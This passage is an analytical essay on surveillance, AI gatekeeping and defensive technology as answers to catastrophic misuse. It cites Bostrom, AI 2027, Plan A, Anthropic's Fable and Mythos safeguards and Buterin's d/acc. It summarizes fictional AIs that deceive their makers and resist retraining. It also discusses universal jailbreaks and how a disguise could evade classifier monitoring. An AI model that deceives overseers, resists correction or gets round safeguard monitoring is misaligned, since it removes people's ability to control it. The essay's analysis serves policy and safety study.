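The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Other people and AI programs monitor the officers to prevent abuse. In one variant, the software first sends an anonymous version of a suspicious feed to 100 randomly chosen people, and the authorities receive the full version only if at least ten of those people think it deserves investigation. In another, the device is a pair of mixed-reality glasses instead of a necklace.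 Encryption would not protect messages from any of these systems, because the cameras record what people type and read.

Bostrom says in a note that the Orwellian name is intentional, to remind readers of the full range of ways in which such a system could be applied. His sketch describes almost entirely a well-run version, with blurred bodies and supervised officers, but the dictatorial vocabulary keeps the potential for abuse in view even where the text lists only safeguards.

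He also claims benefits unrelated to saving civilization. If the system worked as intended, it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime. Societies could then spend less on police, courts and prisons, and they would have less need for harsh sentences. He thinks the savings could plausibly exceed the system's cost. He also expects growth in cultural practices that a lack of trust now inhibits. He gives no examples, but plausible ones are lending things to strangers and letting young children roam a city alone.

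The claim about trust is the weakest of these, because surveillance might make people willing to lend a bicycle to a stranger but unwilling to tell a friend what they really think. Bostrom himself warns that people who believe everything they do is recorded might become guarded and blandly conventional, and that a majority could use the system against people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives.

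Citizens may not remove the tag, except in places where other sensors do the same job, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The rule probably couldn't be softer, because anyone planning an attack would decline to wear an optional tag. Bostrom mentions a partial version in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" have to wear one. That would spare nearly everybody, but it would work only if the next attacker were already on the list. An author who wants interception to stop people who can't be deterred can limit what the observers learn, or what they may do with it, but can't let everyone opt out.

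### Policing in passing

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month forecast of the arrival of superintelligence, with two endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues added the "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome. It includes a surveillance state and a world government, each described in about a sentence.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best model is secretly working against it. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers then build a series of more trustworthy systems, which reach superintelligence with Safer-4 in April 2028. China's leading company has its own system, DeepCent-2, which only pretends to share its makers' goals.

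The two AIs negotiate a treaty directly. DeepCent-2 betrays China in exchange for a share of the resources in space, and hides this from the Chinese government by presenting the treaty as a mutually acceptable peace. To enforce the deal, the AIs design a third system, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to uphold the treaty whatever orders or retraining it later receives. They also design chips that can run only that system. Both countries replace their old chips gradually and at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out, and they inspect each other's progress.

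The plan doesn't require finding every old chip. Once a large majority of the chips on both sides run the new AI, a leader who wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war against the machines at home. This is a clever way to keep peace between states, but it protects much less against individuals, because a few stray chips that could never win a war might still be enough to design a weapon.

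That danger exists in the story. When researchers ask Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do, it offers plans for making and releasing a mirror-life organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. Three months later OpenBrain releases a small version of its successor to the public, and soon ordinary people carry a superintelligent adviser on their phones. The adviser does its best to answer questions about their life plans honestly, "except on certain topics". Weapons may be among those topics, but the story doesn't specify them. Nor does it specify how many people could get hold of a system without the restriction.

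In the account of life in 2029, the government uses a "superintelligent surveillance system" for policing. Some people would find it dystopian, although it mainly targets genuine criminals. It is competently run, and the AI's skill at public relations "smooths over a lot of possible dissent". The account mentions the system's downside only in passing, and no character suffers from it. Nobody in the account refuses surveillance or is shown to have a way to do so. People's acceptance of the system is also poor evidence that it is harmless, because the AI that helps run society shapes what they think of it.

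The story gives much more detail about who holds power. The Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, controls the AIs. Each member can read the logs of every other member's conversations with the models, which makes secret plotting harder. Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the superintelligences have planned for years, and elections follow. Countries then join a federal world government with United Nations branding and "obvious U.S. control". The story presents two plausible futures for the committee, which may give up its power to Congress and eventually to the public, or keep it indefinitely.

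This ending supplies both capacities that Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world might need. He notes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one dominant superpower that could impose a solution in an emergency would be enough. But the characters in *AI 2027* reach this ending through a race with China rather than fear of lone attackers, which may be why the authors never explain what the surveillance needs to detect. The authors don't endorse the ending, which they present as a forecast of how humans might muddle through and stay in control, and they promised to publish quite different recommendations later.

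### Policing as an open proposal

Those recommendations came in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, a second scenario from the AI Futures Project. Its main proposal is called Plan A because it describes what the authors think should happen. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the plan, the two countries would agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

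Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some writing to the new scenario, explains how the verification works in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones through sales records and the heavy power use of data centres. They expect to find 98.5% of them. All these chips go into licensed data centres that the other country can inspect. The planners assume that each side will cheat with the remaining 1.5%, and calculate that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

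Plan A also accepts close monitoring of industry. In its scenario, AIs at the level of the best human experts are curing diseases and driving extremely fast economic growth by the mid-2030s. Somebody could use the technology behind a cancer cure to make a bioweapon or mirror life, so governments confine AI-driven growth to special zones, which all the participating countries monitor heavily. This monitoring has a similar purpose to the High-tech Panopticon, but the cameras would mostly point at factories and laboratories, so someone who lives outside the zones and does harmless work would be watched much less.

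In a 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, proposed replacing much of today's surveillance with "privacy-preserving auditing". Each person's data would stay on their own devices. When the government wanted to know whether someone was a terrorist, it would send in an AI agent that examined the data, reported only the answer and deleted itself.

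This limits what officials learn, but it doesn't let people refuse. In Kokotajlo's description, the government can look whenever it wants, as long as the law allows the question. Rodriguez asked whether a president who wanted to become a dictator might find a way around the limits. Kokotajlo answered that governments already collect a great deal of data, and that he was proposing limits on its use, not more collection. He granted that officials might use the limits as an excuse to collect more, but didn't think that was a good reason to reject them. His answer is weaker against Rodriguez's worry than against the charge that auditing would make things worse. A would-be dictator could stop using the auditing tool and read the data directly.

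Kokotajlo was similarly open about lie detectors, which appear in the scenario in the mid-2030s. Voters press politicians to answer questions while connected to one, and politics becomes more honest. But he said powerful people could instead have used the machines on possible whistleblowers and never submitted to them themselves. He opposed a ban because a government might build the machines in secret anyway.

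He called his answer on terrorism perhaps even less satisfying than his others, and explained that the problem came fifth on his team's list. Plan A relies on strengthening the world's defences, training AIs to refuse dangerous requests, and keeping the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of public hands so that nobody can undo that training. So it accepts a good deal of policing, but it doesn't depend on interception the way Bostrom's sketch does.

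*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) makes the sharpest criticism of the plan's surveillance. Under the standard version of the plan, inspectors tap the optical cables in data centres and can read the traffic as plain text. The reviewer points out that a government could then easily read nearly anything people do with AI, in a world where they use it for business, engineering and politics. The plan reserves some computing power for private use, under a rule that the company must not store what users write, but caps it at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 AI chips. Another 100 million could run with a weaker, probabilistic version of the guarantee, and 100 billion with none. If the world reached all three caps, only about one chip in a million would carry the full guarantee.

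The plan also bans the release of more advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A resident who wanted to avoid monitoring could use the small private allowance, run an older model at home or live without advanced AI. In an economy that runs on AI, any of these choices would be a severe handicap. The reviewer adds that the plan has elaborate mechanisms to keep both countries in the deal but hardly any to make them respect the privacy rule, and that they could drop this rule without affecting the rest of the plan.

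A member of the Plan A team replied that surveillance would probably be worse under nearly every other plan, because fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would see less of how they trained it. The team member also conceded that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the open-weight ban and with far more private use. This helps the critic, because if the plan works without such tight limits on privacy, including them needs a separate justification.

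Alexander defends the plan on different grounds in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper phone or laptop doesn't contain one, and he expects the rules to bother the chip industry far more than they affect the balance between freedom and oppression. He is probably right that few people would need a licence for anything they own. But the reviewer mainly objects to what governments could read, and that could include the questions people send from their phones to the monitored data centres.

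The world institution in Plan A is looser than a world government. Each superpower can destroy the other's AI computing capacity, but would lose its own by doing so. When regulators disagree about whether a new training method is safe, the American and Chinese presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other over the phone. The reviewer thinks that countries would hesitate to sign a deal with no better way to settle disputes. The Plan A team answered that even this would be a significant improvement on the status quo.

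Unlike *AI 2027*, Plan A treats monitoring as something that needs justification and limits. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, still put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments carried out the plan.

### Policing that hardly hurts

Near the end of Plan A, once researchers are very certain that the AIs are trustworthy, governments give them control of what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Human leaders still make everyday policy, but if a leader tries to launch nuclear weapons for no reason, the AI controlling the missiles refuses. Other writers have imagined AIs with much wider authority.

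The physicist Max Tegmark describes several such worlds in *Life 3.0* (2017). In the "benevolent dictator" scenario, a superintelligent AI runs society and divides the Earth into sectors for different ways of life, such as religion, art, learning or pleasure. Rules against harming other people, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence apply in every sector. Each sector can add its own rules, and a person who breaks one of these can usually choose permanent exile from that sector instead of the punishment.

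Tegmark says that everyone in this world knows about the surveillance and policing, and that most people approve. Residents can escape a sector's local rules by moving, but the universal rules apply everywhere. That seems sensible, because the universal rules include the ban on weapons, and one sector without it would endanger all the others. Most of the unhappiness Tegmark describes has other causes. Some residents want more freedom to shape their society, and others find life comfortable but pointless because the AI has removed every real challenge.

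In the "protector god" scenario, the AI intervenes so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. Residents still feel that they control their own lives, but they can't refuse a guardian they don't know about. Tegmark acknowledges that the AI lets some preventable suffering happen to stay hidden, but he doesn't explain how it would handle an attack too large to prevent discreetly.

Tegmark is much more critical of surveillance when humans run it. In the scenario he calls "1984", a human-led surveillance state permanently blocks the development of superintelligence by banning certain kinds of research. Elsewhere in the book he imagines a compulsory "security bracelet" that uploads the wearer's location, health and conversations. It can punish minor offences with electric shocks, and it injects a lethal poison if the wearer tries to remove it. The bracelet gathers much the same information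 as Bostrom's freedom tag, but Tegmark presents it as a warning about totalitarianism, while Bostrom's scenario includes supervised officers and privacy rules. Readers who accept total monitoring in one of these worlds but not in another are mostly reacting to who is in charge.

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, make the watchers more likable than any other work discussed here does. The Culture is a rich interstellar society without money or formal laws. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and giant artificial habitats. The Mind in charge of a habitat can talk to all its billions of inhabitants at once and notices nearly everything that happens there. But Minds have a strong convention against reading people's thoughts without permission. In *Excession* (1996), one ship breaks this convention, and the others shun it and give it an obscene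 nickname.

In *The Player of Games* (1988), a visitor from the Culture tells an official of a brutal empire that, at home, a small intelligent machine called a "slap-drone" follows a murderer around to make sure they never kill again. The official can hardly believe that this is the whole punishment, and the visitor adds that the murderer won't get invited to many parties. The scene is funny, and it makes lifelong surveillance seem milder than any prison. But the Culture assigns the drone only after a murder, which would be too late to stop someone who could kill billions at the first attempt.

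Banks deals with prevention in two later books. In *Surface Detail* (2010), a woman who intends to kill the man who enslaved her gets a slap-drone before she has harmed anyone. She doesn't want it and escapes it only because an eccentric warship offers her a ride. In *Look to Windward* (2000), an outsider comes to a habitat on a secret mission to destroy its Mind and kill billions of people. The attack fails, and the Mind reveals that it already knew about the plot. This is the kind of interception Bostrom describes, and most of the inhabitants never notice it.

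In the Culture, then, the Minds both stop attackers and run the safeguard. Residents can leave their communication devices at home, but they can't refuse a slap-drone. They are free to leave the Culture, and whole groups have done so. To deal with dangers outside the Culture, a secret service called Special Circumstances interferes in other civilizations without their consent. Banks treats this interference as morally troubling, and several of the novels are about the people it damages. The surveillance at home almost never hurts anyone, because he has made the Minds kind, funny and nearly incorruptible.

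## Futures that control the AI systems instead of the people

Many hopeful futures have no freedom tags or slap-drones, even though everyone in them can consult a superintelligence. They usually rely on the AI to refuse dangerous requests. The phone adviser in *AI 2027*, for example, has off-limits topics, which the scenario doesn't specify. Spelled out, this means people may ask a superintelligence for nearly anything, but only through a provider that trains it to refuse help with weapons, watches for attempts to get around the refusals, and vets people who need dangerous knowledge for legitimate work.

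### What a gate does to the numbers

In the earlier example, a billion capable people made 1,000 attempts a year, and defences could let only one in a million succeed to hold the yearly risk near 0.1%. A provider changes this in three steps (the percentages are only illustrative):

1. Refusals lower N, the number of people who have the capability. If 99% of would-be attackers can't get useful help, 10 capable attackers a year remain.
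2. Monitoring lowers s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Making a weapon takes many requests, so the provider has many chances to notice. If it stops 99% of the remaining attackers before they finish, one attack gets past it every ten years.
3. Vetting lets a small group keep full access. With 10,000 approved specialists and the same attack rate, they add about one attempt a century.

Vaccines, police and other outside defences then have to stop about 99 in 100 of the attacks that get past the provider, instead of all but one in a million. That is a large improvement, and it doesn't require people to wear cameras.

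The percentages have to describe attackers, though, who try harder than ordinary users and learn what works. Suppose a weapon takes ten risky requests and the provider has an even chance of catching each one. An attacker would get through about once in 1,000 tries. But if one attacker in 100 has a disguise that fools the provider every time, the overall success rate rises to slightly more than one in 100. If that attacker publishes the disguise, the monitoring may stop hardly anyone until the provider finds out.

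### Fable and Mythos

The AI company Anthropic already runs a small version of this arrangement. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology let the company offer it to all users, while organizations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

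Fable's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI programs that check requests for misuse. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model usually answers it. Flagged cybersecurity questions go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also keeps Fable data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which can reveal an attack spread over many requests.

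Security professionals can get past many of the blocks by proving who they are and what they do. The skill that lets a security team find and fix a flaw also lets a criminal exploit it, as Anthropic explains in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), so the company tries to distinguish the users instead of the questions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access:

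| Level | Who can apply | Typical work | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organizations and individuals | Analysing malware, checking flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organizations | Authorized attacks to test security | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organizations | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | 25 | None |

An independent researcher who wants Defense access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations that want the higher levels must confirm that they run background checks. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

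Approval can be quick. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) reported that Claude blocked their work in the morning and Anthropic approved them that afternoon. OpenAI has a similar policy, and in April 2026 it limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders.

Before Anthropic launched the first version of Fable in June 2026, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards, and didn't find one. But the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such methods completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. This makes sense against cybercriminals, who profit from repeating an attack, but is much less reassuring against someone making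 a pathogen, who may need to succeed only once.

The safeguards also block honest work. At its June launch, Fable passed most questions about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work in fields like virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 then blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), and Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. So the burden on honest users has fallen quickly. But vaccine designers need help with virology, so a society that relies on vaccines for its defence has to vet people well enough to give some of them that help.

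### Why this is still policing

A provider of this kind does preventive policing in Bostrom's sense, because it tries to stop individuals before they act. It resembles the High-tech Panopticon in that AI programs check people's actions in real time, the provider stores records for later investigation, and ordinary users can't switch the monitoring off.

However, the provider learns much less about people than a freedom tag would reveal. It knows what they ask the AI, but not what they do in their kitchens or say to their neighbours. Its usual penalty is also much milder, which matters because most of the people flagged would be innocent. With a billion users and 1,000 attackers, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of honest users would flag ten million of them, about 10,000 for every attacker. The provider can give all ten million weaker answers on a few topics, whereas no decent government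 could arrest people on such evidence.

These advantages shrink as people rely on AI more. If people consult it about their health, marriages and politics, a provider that reads every request may learn more about them than a camera would. If most jobs require AI, losing access could also be a harsher punishment than a fine, and a private company could impose it without a trial. An author who relies on gatekeeping still has to explain who can overrule the gatekeeper.

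Gatekeeping also doesn't stop attackers who don't need AI. If everyone already knows how to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, it doesn't matter that the superintelligence refuses to explain it. The provider can keep its own system from spreading such instructions, but it can't do anything about those that somebody else has published. The freedom tag might still catch a person building the bomb.

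### The Tool AI world

A more cautious kind of future limits what the AI can do as well as what it will agree to do. In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, published two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers under the name AI Pathways. One of them, "Tool AI", describes a society that builds powerful systems with limited agency, which assist people instead of acting on their own. The scenario explores whether such tools could provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI.

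Nearly every expert Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred this kind of future, at least for the near term. A project member told a reader that people mostly saw it as an interim solution. Society could still develop AGI later, once it had adapted to the tools and was better prepared.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who contributed to the scenario, defines Tool AI in *Keep The Future Human* as AI that people can control and use as a tool, not an uncontrollable rival or replacement. The least worrying systems lack at least one of autonomy, generality and high capability. For example, a bot that bids in auctions acts autonomously but can do little else, and a small language model can discuss many subjects but isn't very capable.

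Of the five questions to ask about a depicted world, this future does best on how many people hold the capability. If nobody builds a superintelligence, nobody can ask one for a recipe for ruin, and discovery may stay slow enough for institutions to keep up. A tool that can't act alone also leaves more of the work to the attacker. But a narrow tool can still be dangerous. A program that designs viruses for gene therapy could be capable, narrow and fully under its user's control, and Sotos worries about this sort of "savant" software.

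It is harder to say what would stop a malicious user, because a controllable tool does what its user wants. Keeping AI within Aguirre's definition protects people from AI but still lets them use it against each other. A Tool AI world would therefore need to restrict access to its most dangerous tools. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed "managed access" for biological design tools, with different access for different users. But restricting those tools might not be enough on its own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general AI systems may increasingly be able to imitate some of what a restricted tool does, so providers of general systems would need safeguards too.

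The Future of Life Institute Podcast, which interviewed Erkers, describes Tool AI as a path that prioritizes human oversight and democratic control. Aguirre would also limit computing power to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and would have the owners of AI hardware report its use to national and international agencies. A Tool AI world could fail badly if a country ignored the limits and built the system everyone else had given up, because the others would have only tools to defend themselves with.

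The Foresight Institute's launch post presents the scenario as a way to get major benefits without the risks of developing AGI. It does not address what someone like a leader of Aum Shinrikyo would do with obedient tools.

### One unguarded model

Any future that relies on gatekeeping fails if attackers can get a model that has no safeguards and is capable enough to produce a recipe for ruin. That model doesn't have to match the best one, and once the best models can produce such a recipe, older models will eventually be able to as well.

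Open-weight models are the most obvious gap, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that the developer also can't monitor how people use a downloaded copy. Anthropic's classifiers work because every request passes through a service that the company controls, but a model running on a stranger's computer may have no classifier.

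*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, describes open models catching up with closed ones within a few months. If that continued, each gate would protect people for only those few months. The report recommends openness where people can manage the risks responsibly, and investment in public readiness. This policy is reasonable for models that can do limited harm. For a model that could teach a billion people to make a pathogen, it would presumably rule out open release.

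Even under a complete ban on releasing such models, thieves could still steal the weights, and a rival could train a copy on a model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect distillation, partly because the copies might lack safeguards.

More providers also mean more chances of a leak. *AI 2040* imagines dozens of companies reaching the frontier, so that no small group controls the only superintelligences. If 30 companies each had a 1% chance per year of losing their weights, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 26%. With a single company, it would be 1%. Fewer companies would make leaks rarer, but each company would have more power and so be more dangerous.

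Controlling chips helps, because a thief with stolen weights still needs hardware to run them. For similar reasons, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping both AI chips and weights away from rogue actors. But chips get cheaper and software gets more efficient, so a model that needs a data centre today may run on a desktop computer years later. Chip controls would have to become steadily stricter to keep the same ability out of reach.

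States could also refuse to cooperate. A country that let its companies release models without safeguards would endanger everyone else, much as a country that refused to police its citizens would in Bostrom's argument. Controlling AI systems may spare people from constant surveillance, but it doesn't remove the need for global governance.

### Safe matches

Nielsen thinks that putting safeguards on AI systems is like trying to prevent fires by making matches safe. Societies protect themselves from fire with safer building materials, alarms and fire codes, rather than with matches that won't burn the wrong things. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Somebody might, for a while, make one AI system safe in the narrow sense that it refuses to help attackers. But the danger comes from what nature allows people to do, so it remains for anyone who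 learns enough about nature in another way.

Nielsen also expects the safeguards to be unstable. Understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal, but the safeguards require a consensus that people won't reach about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Nielsen doubts that national militaries would accept a system that withholds knowledge from them, and thinks many open-source groups and idealists would also want different limits. Some companies would have good reasons for an exception, such as developing gene therapies.

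Mythos is an example of how naturally such exceptions arise. It is the same model as Fable with fewer safeguards, so a less restricted version exists from the day Fable comes out, and people with legitimate work have good reasons to use it. Fable's safeguards restrict access to a dangerous capability without removing it, though this doesn't show that vetting fails.

Nielsen also worries that much of this safety work speeds up the danger. Companies pay for it because it makes AI more useful to customers and more acceptable to governments and the press. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a weapon that someone develops years later with another company's model. Anthropic's account of Fable partly supports this, since the company says that safeguards allow it to offer such a capable model to everybody.

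The comparison with matches fits a downloaded model better than one available only through a provider. A match is cheap and works anywhere, and its maker can't take it back. By contrast, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026 and later restored it. Nuclear weapons may be a closer comparison for hosted models, because controls on fissile material have limited their spread for decades. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer chips, while nobody has found a way to keep reducing the fissile material a bomb needs. Nielsen's objection is therefore strongest over the long run, and access controls could still work for some years.

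### Time for the defenders

Restricting access to an AI model may still be worthwhile even if the restriction eventually fails, as long as defenders use the time well. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. It later expanded the programme to about 200 organizations. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

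Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* states that, at the time of the announcement, the company did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 came out less than three months after the first restricted release. Defenders therefore had a real but short head start.

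Whether a few months are enough depends on the defence. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw and release a patch within days, though some users will be slow to install it. Testing a new vaccine and building the factories to make it can take years. Better AI might shorten this, and vetted defenders would get each new model before the public does. But if open models stay only months behind, that head start is too short for any defence that takes years to build.

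Even imperfect safeguards could prevent a lot of harm in the meantime. Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons* (2026) summarizes a survey in which experts estimated that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and that safeguards could bring it nearly back to 0.3%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 14% at the higher rate, compared with 3% at the lower rate. Safeguards would therefore be well worth having even if they lasted only a decade.

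The case for buying time assumes that a defence is possible. If a recipe for ruin is dominant, meaning that no defence can stop it, controls on AI systems would have to work permanently and in every country, and they would have to prevent anyone from rediscovering the recipe independently.

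## Futures that reject surveillance and rely on defence

Access controls on AI mostly give people time to build defences. Some hopeful futures rely on those defences almost entirely. They are meant to avoid both mass surveillance and ruin, since a society has much less need to catch attackers if their attacks fail.

### Making attacks fail

To stop an attack, the police have to find the attacker among billions of people in time. An air filter removes a virus whether a cult released it, a laboratory leaked it or it came from a bat. The people who install the filter don't need to know who wants to kill them or how many such people there are, so it matters less that nobody can measure the apocalyptic residual. Filters also prevent colds and flu in years when nobody attacks.

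Defence against contagious disease doesn't have to be complete, either. An outbreak grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Suppose clean indoor air has cut this number to 1.5 for some new virus. Suppose also that 60% of people wear masks and stay at home when a detector goes off, and that this prevents 70% of the infections they would otherwise pass on. The number then falls to about 0.87, and the outbreak dies out even though 40% of people ignored the warning. An attacker who infected 1,000 people would cause about 7,700 cases instead of several billion.

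The best case for defence is that it lets a society survive and learn from an attack that could otherwise have devastated civilization. It also leaves room for people who refuse to take part, which the High-tech Panopticon can't do.

Defence is a much better answer to engineered diseases than to easy nukes. A nuclear blast doesn't spread from person to person as a disease does, so protecting 60% of a country's buildings does nothing for the rest.

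### Getting the defence first

Bostrom's policy of differential technological development favours protective technologies over dangerous ones. It doesn't require preventing a dangerous invention forever, because the order in which technologies arrive also matters. In Nielsen's example, intercontinental missiles are less of a threat if an effective missile shield exists before many countries have the missiles.

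Technologies are hard to sort into protective and dangerous ones. A country with a good shield could attack others with less fear of retaliation, which brings back the "safe first strike". Research on viruses can also help attackers. Nielsen mentions an experiment that accidentally made mousepox more lethal, and later work that made it lethal even to vaccinated mice. Air filters are much easier to classify, because nobody can do much harm with one. That alone would make them a good first investment, and they also work on viruses that vaccines don't.

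### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the Ethereum blockchain, has built a wider programme around this idea. He calls the programme d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration (Buterin, 2025). He wants people to speed up technology, but to favour technologies that protect over those that harm, and technologies that spread power over those that concentrate it.

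Buterin explains each part by describing what happens without it. If people accelerate technology without favouring defence, attacks become easy, and the result is either a catastrophe or a protector who takes power and keeps it. If they try to stop technology, whoever cheats gets ahead, though he grants that efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons have worked so far. If they build defences without caring about decentralization, they may end up with Bostrom's freedom tag, which Buterin quotes as an extreme case of central control.

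His main objection to central control is that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He cites Covid, where research that several governments funded may have started the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The second example is stronger, because the origin of the virus is still disputed. Failing to recognize airborne spread would also be harmful in a society that relies on clean air. But governments also helped pay for vaccines that arrived within a year, so the pandemic doesn't show that a decentralized response would have gone better overall.

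Buterin also thinks that defence and freedom support each other. Small communities can govern themselves without a powerful protector where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, but where attack is easy he expects war and then rule by the strongest. Someone who cares about liberty therefore has a reason to want good defences even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. In the 2026 conversation *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande discuss the related idea of "sanctuary technology", which means systems that provide safety and coordination without removing individual freedom.

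### Sheep and wolves

In a July 2025 essay about *AI 2027*, Buterin says that defensive technology should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". He complains that people who discuss the vulnerable world hypothesis often assume that only a dominant power with universal surveillance could keep everyone safe. Daniel Kokotajlo reposted the essay with comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

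He objects to that solution for two reasons. In a world with several great powers, none of them can build such a system without alarming the others. And a powerful AI could take over a central defence and use it to attack. An AI that captured the High-tech Panopticon could locate and stop its opponents, whereas it would gain far less from capturing one town's air filters.

Buterin therefore wants local authorities to run physical security, using technology that is open source or that they developed themselves. He worries that governments will get lazy and all depend on one contractor, such as Palantir. But local control isn't enough if every town runs the same program, because an attacker who finds one flaw can use it everywhere. The towns need defences that fail in different ways, which cost more than copying a good design.

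### A pandemic in 2042

Buterin imagines life in such a world. In 2042 the news reports a new virus, and prediction markets put the chance of at least 10,000 cases in the reader's city at 60%. Wastewater monitoring and open-source analysis of social media caught the last two potential pandemics before they could spread. This time scientists sequence the virus, and by the next day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it from a single breath or from 15 minutes in a room. Within weeks, any modern medical facility should be able to make a vaccine from open-source instructions.

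In the scenario, most people do nothing about the outbreak at first, because filters and ventilation already protect them. The reader has an immune condition, so a personal AI on the reader's own device recommends only the restaurants with the safest air. The AI relies on data from thousands of other people's devices. Two cryptographic tools, zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy, protect those people. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, and differential privacy adds enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution. Two months later the outbreak is over. About 60% of people wore a mask when their tester beeped and stayed at home when they tested positive, which was enough to stop a disease that might otherwise have been five times worse than Covid.

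The virus in this story behaves like a natural one, but an attacker could choose a virus that spreads quietly, or release several together. Buterin's July essay adds detectors that read any genetic sequence in the environment, including those nobody has seen before. The essay estimates that better air might cut transmission fourfold, fast warnings threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system in the airways 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction. Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 and says it would stop even measles.

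The claim about measles holds only at the top of that range. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so the disease would still spread after a tenfold cut. The multiplication also assumes that the protections reach everyone. If a fifth of transmission happens in places without them, the overall reduction is only about fourfold. A fourfold reduction would still have been enough to stop many past outbreaks, but an attacker can look for a virus that spreads too easily for that to stop it.

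Buterin expects software security to favour defence in the long run. An attacker with a superintelligent bug-finder can do great damage while nobody else has one. Once developers have one too, they can search their code before they release it, leaving little for an attacker to find. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an early version of this. Buterin cites a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, but the figures come from an AI-generated survey, so they add little support. His better argument is that if millions of superintelligent AIs can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, they are much weaker than *AI 2027* supposes. He admits that he is more optimistic than most security experts.

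The personal AI would also protect its user from manipulation. Buterin mentions a Taiwanese app, Message Checker, that scans a phone's messages for suspicious links and rumours. He imagines a much more capable successor that helps a person judge what an even more capable AI tells them. It would run locally and act in its user's interests, so no company could secretly turn it against them.

An AI that runs on its user's own computer and obeys only that user would also be useful to a member of a doomsday cult. A society that gives everyone such an AI gives up most of the protection that gatekeeping offers. In the earlier arithmetic, N goes back towards a billion, and the defences have to compensate for the lost protection.

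### What fire safety costs

A society can protect itself from a common danger without controlling everyone who might cause it. The best evidence for this is Nielsen's comparison with fire, which he also uses to argue against safeguards on AI systems. Anyone can buy matches, and some people are arsonists, yet modern cities rarely burn down. Fire safety cost the United States more than $300 billion in 2014, nearly 2% of its economic output. Nielsen notes that many people dislike the fire code, but it protects everyone at once, as childhood vaccination does.

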